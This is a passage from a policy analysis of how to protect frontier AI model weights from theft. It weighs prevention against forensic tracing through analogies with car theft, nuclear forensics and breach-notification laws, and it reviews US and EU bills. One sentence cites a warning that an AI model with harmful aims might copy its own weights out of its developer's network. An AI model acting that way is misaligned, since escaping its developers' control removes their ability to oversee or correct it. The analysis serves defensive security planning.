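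LoJack appears to prevent far more thefts per device. Preventing one theft takes 34 immobilisers over a car's life of about 14.5 years, or some 490 device-years, compared with three for LoJack. But LoJack's figure comes from the first few devices in central cities with a lot of car theft, while the European rule also covered cars that nobody was likely to steal. The comparison supports hidden tracking as a cheap supplement to locks when thieves have to sell what they take, but it doesn't show that tracking could replace them.

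Cheap cars gained more than expensive ones. The table converts the 2013 version's estimates from logarithms into percentages.

| Class of car | Estimated fall in theft |
|---|---|
| City car | 49% |
| Economy | 53% |
| Compact | 29% |
| Mid-size | 27% |
| Executive | 15% (too uncertain to rule out no effect) |

The immobiliser did least to protect new executive cars, the ones thieves wanted most. Before it was introduced, thieves stole them about four times as often as new city cars. Dutch police investigators thought the device mainly stopped people who wanted a joyride or a lift home after a night out. Professionals had more skill and more to gain. Weight theft follows the same pattern, since a developer at SL3 can stop most criminals but not a determined state.

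Farrell (2025), in *The great American car crime decline*, argues that the Dutch estimate is too low. About a fifth of Dutch cars already had an immobiliser when the study period began, the sample left out sports and luxury cars, and the study measured displacement while thieves still had plenty of unprotected cars to steal. His own evidence comes from General Motors, which began fitting immobilisers to its most frequently stolen models in 1986. The theft rate for new cars of those models fell from an average of 9.5 per 1,000 in 1983–88 to 2.1 in 1992–95. The rate for similar American models without the device barely changed, from 4.5 to 4.3.

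These figures are hard to explain without the immobiliser. Farrell goes further and credits it with the whole 80% fall in American vehicle theft between 1990 and 2020. The evidence for that claim is weaker, because it is largely the timing of the decline and similar patterns in other countries.

The American figures also suggest what could happen if only some AI developers improve their security. As General Motors and Ford protected their cars most at risk of theft, thefts of Chryslers and Hondas increased. Chrysler's share of stolen new vehicles rose from 8.5% in 1985 to about a quarter in 1994. Farrell thinks thieves had probably moved to the next easiest targets. This displacement shrank once other manufacturers fitted immobilisers too. It would be just as useful if security improved at the same time at all the developers whose models a state might want to steal.

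Thieves also looked for ways around the immobiliser. Some stole keys from showrooms, changing rooms and jackets in restaurants, much as a hacker steals an employee's password instead of breaking the encryption. About ten years after the European rule, thieves learned to reprogram a car's electronics and start the engine without the original key. General Motors replaced its first immobiliser after people found weaknesses in it, and British industry standards went through six generations of the device between 1993 and 2014. Denial needs this kind of upkeep, and an AI developer can't expect a decade before attackers catch up, because a state has far more resources than a car thief. However, most weights don't need protection for that long.

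The standard of success is the part of the car theft comparison that applies least to model weights. A 40% fall in car theft is a major success because each prevented theft saves one car. If better security cut the number of successful thefts of a model from five to three, three thieves would still have permanent copies, and any of them could give the file to others. An immobiliser also costs €50 and only requires the driver to take out the key, whereas SL4 security slows research every day.

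### Marking the parts

Marking car parts is much closer to lineage forensics. A 1984 American law required carmakers to put identifying numbers on 14 parts of the models that thieves stole most often. Police could then recognise a stolen door or engine after a chop shop had separated it from the rest of the car. Congress hoped this would deter professional thieves.

Marking car parts with numbers had little lasting effect on theft. Farrell recounts that the federal road safety agency found up to 20% less theft of new marked cars than expected, but the benefit seemed to have vanished by the time the cars were two years old. The agency thought that professional thieves might have learned to remove the numbers. The criminologists Maxfield and Clarke concluded in a later review that marking had done little to reduce theft. Many police officers and repair shops knew little about it, and starting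 an investigation took a lot of resources. The numbers also couldn't deter joyriders, who don't sell parts, or thieves who shipped whole cars abroad.

Several of these weaknesses also apply to model weights. A fingerprint deters nobody if cloud companies, customers and foreign governments never check for it. If an intelligence service uses a stolen model in secret, the fingerprint may be intact, but as with the marks on a stolen car that has been exported, nobody who cares about it will see it.

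The comparison with car parts is weaker when it comes to how easily the marks can be removed. A thief can grind a number off a door without damaging it, but MDIR recognised two models even after added noise had ruined them. However, parts marking seems to have worked for about two years before thieves adapted, and early published results in lineage forensics may similarly overstate how well it will work once thieves adapt.

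The 1984 law did reduce theft indirectly. A manufacturer could avoid marking a model's parts by fitting an antitheft device that regulators considered as effective as marking, and many chose immobilisers. The marking requirement therefore encouraged prevention through this exemption. There is no sign that manufacturers improved their locks because marked parts made thefts easier to prove.

### Tracing nuclear material to its owner

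Nuclear forensics can also lead investigators to the state that lost the material, which may have had no part in its use. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium contain contaminants and other markers that vary with how and where they were made. After a terrorist bombing or a seizure of smuggled material, analysts can compare these markers with known samples to work out where the material came from. Many states hold material that another state produced, so investigators also want to identify the "last legal owner".

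American defence planners took an interest because terrorists are hard to deter. Terrorists may have no territory to retaliate against and may be willing to die, so the planners hoped to deter the states that terrorists would have to get the material from. In October 2006 President Bush warned that the United States would hold North Korea "fully accountable" if it passed on nuclear weapons or material.

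A state in that position would probably say that the material had been stolen, whether or not this was true. Some policymakers therefore wanted to treat a state that claims theft much like one that supplied the terrorists on purpose. Anders Corr's 2005 article *Deterrence of Nuclear Terror* had proposed a "negligence doctrine" under which the United States would threaten to retaliate against careless custodians. The threat would give governments a reason to guard their material better.

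Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, supports a more limited version in his foreword to Decker's *Before the First Bomb Goes Off* (2011). He would impose consequences, from financial reparations to military retaliation, on states that *knowingly* let terrorists acquire weapons or material. Other governments would judge a state less harshly after a theft if it had met an agreed "gold standard" of security and let outsiders confirm it. This would reward good security even when it fails, unlike a threat to punish every loss.

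In *Before the Day After*, published by the Arms Control Association in 2008, Daniel Chivers and three co-authors criticised the emphasis on retaliation. They argued that retaliating against a state that had tried in good faith to prevent a theft would probably achieve little, and that cooperating with it would be a better way to prevent the next attack. Deterrence based on tracing a bomb after it explodes also discourages terrorists from using nuclear material but does not stop them from acquiring it.

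Chivers and his co-authors proposed using forensics earlier, on material that police seize from smugglers. Any such material proves that security failed somewhere, and forensics can help to show where. The responsible state would then have to improve its protection or face condemnation, a place on a public watch list, fines or, in grave cases, referral to the UN Security Council. They saw tracing leaks as a way to judge security by its results, despite the lack of clear rules. States held more than 3,730 tons of weapons-usable material under widely differing national standards, and few would let foreigners inspect their guards and locks.

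The idea is sensible but untested. It also judges states only by intercepted leaks, so a state whose smugglers are never caught would look more secure than one whose police catch them. Decker cites 18 confirmed incidents involving highly enriched uranium or plutonium since 1993, which is too few to rank dozens of custodians.

There are other reasons to doubt that attribution deters much. Decker says it needs both reliable evidence and an assured response, and the response is the harder part. Experts cited by Chivers and his co-authors believed that most of the material seized up to 2008 was Russian. It is hard to imagine the United States attacking Russia because a Russian guard took a bribe. When the Security Council debated Resolution 1540, which requires states to protect such material, Britain assured worried governments that the draft "was not about coercion or enforcement".

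Forensics also depends on reference samples, which states have good reasons to withhold. Allison asks in the foreword why a state would catalogue its material if the catalogue could later prove it culpable. Decker adds that if investigators have already traced one batch of lost material to a state and more may be missing, the state may fear that helping them find the rest will bring further punishment. She thinks governments can learn from other fields in which wrongdoers still cooperate.

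Chivers and his colleagues considered a complete international library highly unlikely. American officials might also object, because samples could reveal how their weapons laboratories work. A partial library would still help, because existing collections can rule out some sources quickly. States could share less sensitive data widely and the rest only bilaterally. Bush's warning to North Korea reportedly relied on American access to samples held by the IAEA. Allison adds that a state that refuses to take part would make itself a suspect.

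The focus on the custodian applies almost exactly to weights. A lineage match is better evidence of whose security failed than of who broke in. If criminals used a stolen American model to attack hospitals in Europe, European governments could demand compensation from the developer or Washington without knowing who stole it. Like liability, a negligence doctrine for weights would encourage developers to improve their security but also to conceal thefts. Allison's lighter treatment of custodians that meet a standard would weaken the incentive to conceal them.

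A reference library could be easier to build for models than for plutonium. Before releasing a model, a developer could deposit its fingerprint or token table with a trusted laboratory, and the date of the deposit would help show which of two related models came first. A collection of models known to be independent would also let investigators measure false positives properly. But thieves would want to steal the library, because they could use it to practise evading the tests. Like states, some developers would also refuse to contribute because a match would expose their own failure.

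The physical facts of nuclear smuggling carry over much less well to model weights. Police who seize smuggled plutonium take it away from the smugglers. Weights can be copied, so investigators who find a stolen file can only try to close the route before the next theft.

### Telling people about a data breach

A California law that took effect in 2003 required firms to notify people whose personal data they had lost, and every US state now has a similar law. Lawmakers hoped that notified customers would protect themselves and that firms would improve their security to avoid embarrassment.

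States adopted these laws at different times, which allowed Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti to estimate the laws' effect in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011). They used identity theft reports made to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 and found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. By one estimate they cite, breaches caused at most 35% of identity thefts with a known cause. If the same share applies to all identity thefts, the laws reduced total identity theft by only about 2%. The true effect could be somewhat larger, because people who receive a breach notice may be more likely to report a theft.

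The result doesn't show whether firms or customers became more careful. A customer who learns of a breach can cancel a card or watch for loans in their name, which would reduce identity theft even if no firm changed anything. Raviv Murciano-Goroff studied the firms in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?* (2019). He used the age of the software on their web servers as a sign of how seriously they took security, since old versions often contain known flaws. The laws made the software only slightly newer. Software age is a narrow measure, since a firm might have spent more on encryption or staff training instead. Still, the finding gives little support to the hope that compulsory disclosure alone would persuade a developer to pay for SL4.

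A frontier developer might respond more strongly to disclosure laws than an ordinary firm. It has one extremely valuable secret, a few large investors and a government that watches it closely, so a disclosed theft would attract much more attention than the loss of a customer database. But disclosure laws, like liability, also give a firm a reason not to look for breaches.

The benefit of warning people carries over only partly to model weights. A bank can cancel a stolen card number and issue a new one within days, but a developer can't cancel stolen weights. Notice of a theft would mainly help the thief's likely targets prepare, and many of them may not be the developer's customers.

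## Dividing effort between prevention and forensics

Developers and governments can guard weights and prepare to trace them at the same time, so what they have to decide is where to spend the next dollar. From the public's point of view, it should go wherever it most reduces the expected social loss, which counts the harm to everyone and not only to the developer. For each kind of thief, that loss is

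*t* × *s* × *M*

Here *t* is the chance of an attempt, *s* is the chance that it succeeds, and *M* is the total harm from a successful theft after victims' efforts to limit it. Security mainly lowers *s*, but also lowers *t* if thieves know about it. Forensics lowers *t* if thieves fear exposure, and lowers *M* if a quick ban or warning protects people. Because the loss is the product of all three, halving any one of them halves the loss.

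### An example with two thieves

Suppose a commercial rival and a foreign intelligence service might each try to steal a developer's model weights, and the service would use the model in secret. The numbers here are invented. The rival has a 20% chance of trying and a 30% chance of succeeding if it tries, and would do $3 billion of harm if it succeeded. The service has a 30% chance of trying and a 60% chance of succeeding if it tries, and would do $10 billion of harm.

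A $100 million security project would cut the rival's chance of success to 10% and the service's to 40%. A $20 million forensic programme would cut the chance of an attempt by the rival to 8% and the resulting harm to $2 billion. It would cut the chance of an attempt by the service only to 29%.

| Thief | Expected loss now | With security project | With forensic programme | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
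| Commercial rival | $180m | $60m | $48m | $16m |
| Intelligence service | $1,800m | $1,200m | $1,740m | $1,160m |
| Total | $1,980m | $1,260m | $1,788m | $1,176m |

The forensic programme saves $192 million, or $9.60 per dollar spent, and the security project saves $720 million, or $7.20 per dollar spent. The forensic programme should therefore come first, but it leaves 90% of the expected loss in place, because most of that loss comes from a thief who never shows anyone the model. The security project is still worth building afterwards, when it would save $612 million.

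This result depends heavily on how well security works against a state. If the pessimists among RAND's experts are right, the project might cut the service's chance of success only from 60% to 59%. It would then save $61 million beyond what the forensic programme saves, which is less than the project costs. To pay for itself, the project has to lower that chance by about 2.4 percentage points.

### Which thief and which harm

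The best use of the money also depends on what the thief wants to do. The table shows which approach helps against each combination of thief and harm.

| Thief | Lost sales | Lost lead in capability | Misuse without safeguards | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | Both, if companies are afraid to buy stolen weights | Prevention | Prevention | Prevention |
| Insiders | Both | Both, if they take the weights to a company that sells the model | Prevention | Both, if each copy has its own fingerprint |
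| Commercial rivals | Both | Mostly prevention | Prevention | Both |
| States | Both, if their companies sell the model | Prevention | Prevention, plus warnings from network logs | Prevention |

Forensics is most useful against commercial rivals, especially those that publish their weights. Multiplier's *Securing AI from exfiltration* notes that most known frontier models from China are completely open. If a company published a stolen model this way, investigators could run the most accurate tests on it.

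Forensics does little about public release, but insiders are a partial exception. An employee who leaks the file usually lives where the police can make an arrest, and a separate fingerprint in each copy would help identify the leaker. An employee with access to two copies could compare them and find the differences, so fingerprinting works best when few people can access more than one.

Only prevention helps much against a state that uses a stolen model in secret, and such a state may do the most harm. A large country's government should therefore expect to spend most of its money for protecting weights on prevention, even if the first few million dollars do more good in forensics.

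### What each approach costs

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what it would cost a frontier developer to reach SL4 or SL5. The cost would vary a lot between companies. In the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, the rules for buildings depend on which threats worry the developer. A company worried about sabotage and stolen research ideas has more to protect than one worried only about weights and encryption keys. The draft's staff programme also requires permanent teams to vet and monitor people and handle employment law.

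IAPS cites Epoch AI data suggesting that OpenAI and Anthropic together have spent more than $18 billion on computing power for research and development since 2024. Security measures that cost 5% as much would come to $900 million. If their restrictions also left a tenth of the computing power idle, the waste would be $1.8 billion, twice the direct cost. A developer that budgets only for guards, buildings and equipment could therefore miss most of the expense.

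No one has published the total cost of a national forensic programme either. Some tests cost almost nothing; Parikh's check of online services cost $7.20. Investigators, intelligence officers and lawyers cost far more, and a country that imposes sanctions also loses trade and may face retaliation.

A few tests could be extremely expensive at frontier scale. Thakur and Khoury's method needs 99 comparison models to guarantee a false-positive rate of 1%, and at GPT-4's reported training cost, those models would cost $7.7 billion. MDIR avoids this expense.

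A developer can record a fingerprint in days, but SL5 takes years to prepare, so a developer that waits until the expected loss justifies SL5 will start too late. It makes sense to pay early for the slowest parts, such as a site the developer can shield later, even if the same money would do more good elsewhere this year.

### Measures that serve both aims

Some measures help both to prevent a theft and to investigate it. If a measure cuts the chance that a theft succeeds by 20% and the harm from a successful theft by 10%, it cuts the expected loss by 28%, so these measures are often the best ones to adopt first.

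Access logs are the clearest case of a measure that serves both prevention and forensics. They record who opened the weights, from which machine, and how much data left. Software that reads the logs as they arrive can stop a theft in progress, and investigators can use the same records later to work out what happened. Investigators can only do this if the developer keeps the logs for a long time. A rival might release a derivative a year after the break-in, too late for investigators to use logs that the developer deletes after 90 days. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would make large developers keep their audit reports for as long as a model is in use, plus five years. A similar period would suit access logs.

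A register of copies lists every device that holds the weights. The developer can use it to find and delete the copies it doesn't need, each of which is another target. After a theft, investigators can use it to see which machines to examine, and if the copies have separate fingerprints, they can match a recovered copy to its entry.

Developers can also share what they learn about attacks. One company can then close the route that a thief used against another, and investigators can see whether the same group attacked both. In July, Sen. Adam Schiff's office (2026) announced a bipartisan bill that would let AI developers exchange information about security threats and coordinate their responses, with safeguards against anti-competitive behaviour. Competitors that cooperate worry about antitrust law, so legal permission could matter more than money for this kind of sharing.

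Independent audits can find weaknesses and confirm that the logs and register exist. But each auditor is another person who might copy or reveal something. The July FRONTIER text addresses this risk by letting developers require auditors to work on site and take nothing away, including notes.

### What investigators need before a theft

Forensic preparation takes little effort, but much of it is useless if it starts after the weights are stolen. If a developer first produces a fingerprint during a dispute, the suspect can argue that the developer designed the test to fit them. Depositing the fingerprint with a trusted laboratory beforehand avoids this. The developer should also deposit fingerprints of its unreleased models, since a thief may prefer those.

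A developer that doesn't trust the laboratory could deposit only a cryptographic hash of the fingerprint. A thief who steals the hash learns nothing useful from it. If the developer later produces the fingerprint, anyone can hash it and confirm that the developer had it on the date of the deposit. This removes much of the risk that thieves will use a central library to practise evading tests, but investigators can't search the market for matches until the developer shows them the fingerprint.

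Governments also need to settle which tests they will accept, because allies that have already approved a method can't easily reject it when the result is inconvenient. Maldonado wants the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to develop standards for forensic attribution, and wants allies such as Britain, Japan, Canada and France to agree on norms against state-backed theft. Her concern is distillation, but agreement on tests would be even more useful for stolen weights, because the tests can be much stronger.

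The standard of proof should depend on the penalty. If a suspect model's answers are similar to those of the stolen model, that is enough to justify asking for the suspect's weights. Matching weights could justify banning the product, regardless of where the company got them. Sanctions on a government should also require evidence that connects it to the break-in. Officials should decide beforehand how to treat a refusal to hand over the weights.

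IAPS describes two existing standards in US law that officials could use. To put a company on the Entity List, they need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it is acting against US security or foreign policy interests, which is far less than a criminal court would require. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 covers foreign persons who knowingly took part in, or benefited from, a significant theft of trade secrets that threatens national security or economic stability. The president must impose at least five of twelve listed sanctions on those he identifies. The government first used this law in February 2026.

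IAPS admits that applying the 2022 law to distillation would be a novel interpretation. The law fits stolen weights much better, because a developer that guards its weights properly has a strong claim that they are trade secrets. It also covers people who knowingly benefit from a theft, so the government could punish a company that bought stolen weights without proving who broke in. The United States therefore mainly lacks an agreed way to prove a theft and a willingness to act on the proof.

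### Who should pay

Developers should pay for protection against criminals and ordinary insiders, because they profit from the models and would bear much of the loss from a theft. If governments paid for it, they would often be buying security the company would have bought anyway.

Deciding who should pay for protection against states is harder. In the earlier investment example, the developer suffers only a fifth of the total harm from a theft. One view is that the public should pay for the rest of the protection because the public benefits from it. The opposing view is that a company that creates a dangerous asset should pay to guard it, as a chemical plant pays for its own safety systems. The second view is more convincing when the company is highly profitable, because the cost of protection becomes part of the price of the model. It is also more convincing when the same rule applies to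 every frontier developer, because no company then falls behind domestic competitors by paying.

Developers lack more than money. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that companies may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers to vet their staff well enough for SL5. Governments would have to provide these even if developers paid. They can also press chip makers to add security features that no single customer could demand.

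Governments should pay for most attribution work, because one national team can serve every developer and only a government can impose sanctions. A government could still recover some of the cost through fees. The July FRONTIER text would charge large developers fees to cover the cost of registering them, and a forensic laboratory could be partly funded the same way.

Before a government decides what to require, it has to find out how exposed the weights are. Cybersecurity Dive reports that a draft House bill from June 2026 would have the Government Accountability Office audit the measures that protect the weights. An audit with access to the companies' systems would also resolve Anthropic's objection that RAND had assessed the company from outside.

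### What laws and bills ask of developers

Governments can require developers to describe their security, meet a minimum standard, report thefts, let auditors in or pay for harm. The main laws and proposals combine these requirements in different ways. As of early December 2026, none of the three federal bills in the table had become law.

| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Mainly favours | Main weakness against weight theft |
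|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Reporting | A theft that injures nobody isn't reportable |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Act binding, code voluntary | Prevention, with reporting | Developers choose much of their own security goal |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised House bill | Reporting and outside review | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill | Prevention, through licensing | Approval may come after the riskiest period |
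| SAFE AI Act | House discussion draft | Prevention, with liability | Most measures start after 18 months |

California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against insiders and outsiders, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). The law sets no minimum standard for that security. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*.

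The definition of an incident leaves a serious gap. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) quotes it as covering exfiltration of weights that "results in death, bodily injury," or certain catastrophic harms. Under this definition, a developer has nothing to report if an intelligence service copies a model and quietly uses it for research. If a stolen model does hurt someone, the report comes too late to warn the first victims.

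The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in New York and Illinois that also rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares California's and New York's laws with a federal draft, notes that the draft doesn't require actual harm before an incident counts. That change would improve detection of weight theft more than a shorter deadline would.

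The EU goes further on prevention. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. A company that signs the security chapter states which attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, and adopts measures to stop them. It also keeps a register of the devices that hold its weights and has five days to report a serious breach, such as the theft of weights, even if no one is hurt.

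The attackers named in the code are roughly those that SL3 is meant to stop. Signatories must also plan for any other attackers they expect, and a frontier developer could hardly claim not to expect attacks from states. The protection required against states will depend on how strictly European officials judge what is adequate.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act is mainly about making theft visible. It counts unauthorised access to weights as a critical safety incident even if no harm follows, and gives developers 72 hours to report it to a new Commerce Department official. *Congress moves at tech pace* observes that three of the bill's four kinds of incident require no harm. A developer that broke the reporting rules could pay up to $1 million per violation per day. Privately held developers would also have to name anyone who owns at least 5% of the company, which would help officials spot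 the financial pressure that RAND warns about.

The deadline starts running only when the developer has enough facts to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has happened. A company that ignores a strange entry in its logs may never reach that point. The bill partly deals with this through annual audits, but the audits check whether a developer followed its own framework, so a company that promised little could pass.

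The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would face a stricter review at least every six months. A licensed outside organisation would judge whether their protection is adequate. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That could excuse weak security for a very useful model, although cheap improvements would still be worth making.

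By December, Representative Lori Trahan had put forward a revised version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as the least prescriptive of the three federal bills, with no binding federal safety standards, and reports that none of the three overrides stronger state laws. The July version would have blocked new state rules on auditing and incident reporting, so the change leaves states free to close California's gap themselves.

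Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would check compliance. Refusing approval is a powerful threat because it delays the developer's income. But a model can exist for months before its release, and stealing it then gives a thief the longest advantage. An approval requirement protects the weights much better if the regulator checks security before training ends.

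The SAFE AI Act would cover more of that period. Hashim and colleagues say it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before even internal use, and would require models to meet government safety standards. If those standards covered the security of the weights, they would be the strongest prevention requirement in any of the bills. The evaluators would need careful vetting because they would also be attractive recruits for a foreign intelligence service.

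The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That clearly fits a model that breaks into another company's systems by itself. It fits a stolen model less well, because a thief who uses it to attack a hospital does so intentionally. A rule aimed at weight theft would have to make a developer with poor security liable for what the thief does.

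*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a bill that would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would wait 18 months, while developers released several generations of models. Emergency orders also wouldn't stop a foreign intelligence service from using stolen copies, because it wouldn't obey them.

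### The case for security first

Supporters of a security-first approach would spend nearly all the money on prevention until developers can resist theft by states. Their best argument is that prevention works without a political decision and protects against thieves forensics can't reach. It also protects research code and unpublished ideas, which lineage tests can't trace.

Security spending also covers a danger that forensic spending doesn't. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an AI model with harmful aims might try to copy its own weights out of the developer's network, and they say the defences against this overlap substantially with those against states. A threat of sanctions would have no effect on such a model.

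Critics object that strict security slows research, so a country could lose the lead it is trying to protect. Multiplier says that security teams at AI companies want more protection but try to avoid slowing development. Whether strict security is worthwhile depends heavily on how much it slows research. If a developer leads a foreign rival by six months and security slows its work by 10%, it loses about 1.2 months of that lead each year. A theft that lets the rival catch up eliminates all six months. Considering only the lead, the security is worthwhile if it cuts the yearly chance of such a theft by at least 20 percentage points. If the slowdown is 2%, a cut of four points is enough.

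This calculation leaves out the harm from misuse of the stolen model, which strengthens the case for security, and the public benefits of faster research, which weaken it. Developers can limit the slowdown by applying the strictest rules only to models above a capability threshold, as the SL5 draft does. But each company chooses its own threshold, and a company in a hurry has a reason to set it too high.

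Others doubt that anyone can reach SL5. They may be right, at least for this decade, given the open questions about chips and staff vetting. That is a good reason to delay the most expensive steps until engineers know whether they work, but not to leave spare copies of the weights on ordinary servers or to let data leave without a limit. A developer that falls short of SL5 may still delay a thief until the model has lost much of its value.

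### The case for early attribution and sanctions

Supporters of attribution would build the forensic system and threaten sanctions now, while developers are still years from SL5. The preparations are cheap and quick, and one programme protects every developer in the country. A thief who fears sanctions for stealing any American model can't avoid them by targeting a different company. The response to the first proven theft will also shape what other states expect, so a government gains a lot from being ready to punish it.

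Much of the money spent on forensics would be wasted without a credible penalty. IAPS argues in its analysis of distillation that "detection without credible enforcement is unlikely to alter adversary incentives." A larger forensic budget can't make a president willing to confront a powerful rival, and the slow response to distillation suggests that this willingness is what's missing. Alongside penalties, IAPS wants NIST to develop minimum defences against distillation, including access controls and monitoring.

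The case for forensics therefore best supports a small early programme to record model fingerprints, agree on tests and commit the government to penalties. It is a weak reason to postpone security against states that would keep a stolen model secret.

### Forensic support in return for minimum security

A third proposal is to offer help tracing stolen weights to developers that meet a minimum security standard. This condition addresses the danger that better forensics will make developers careless, and it resembles Graham Allison's "gold standard" for states that hold nuclear material.

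The reward doesn't need to be large. In the earlier investment example, fewer theft attempts left the $100 million security project $20 million short of paying for itself. A limit on liability worth slightly more than $20 million, available only if the developer builds the project, would make the project worth building. If the limit also depended on prompt reporting, the developer would have a reason to report a theft.

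A government can't sensibly withhold all help, however. If a dangerous model is stolen, hospitals and power companies urgently need to know who has it, however careless the developer was. A threat not to investigate would also have little effect, because everyone would expect the government to investigate anyway. The government should investigate regardless and apply the condition only to benefits for the company, such as limited liability, public contracts or help in recovering lost sales.

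The arrangement also needs a standard that auditors can check. RAND didn't design its levels for this, but Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft as an addition to NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that many organisations already use. Regulators could write similar additions for lower levels. They might require something close to SL3 for every frontier model now and SL4 for models that a state would make a priority, with enough notice for developers to order the equipment. Attackers will improve and a fixed minimum would soon be too weak, so regulators would have to update it regularly and test it against real attempts to break in.
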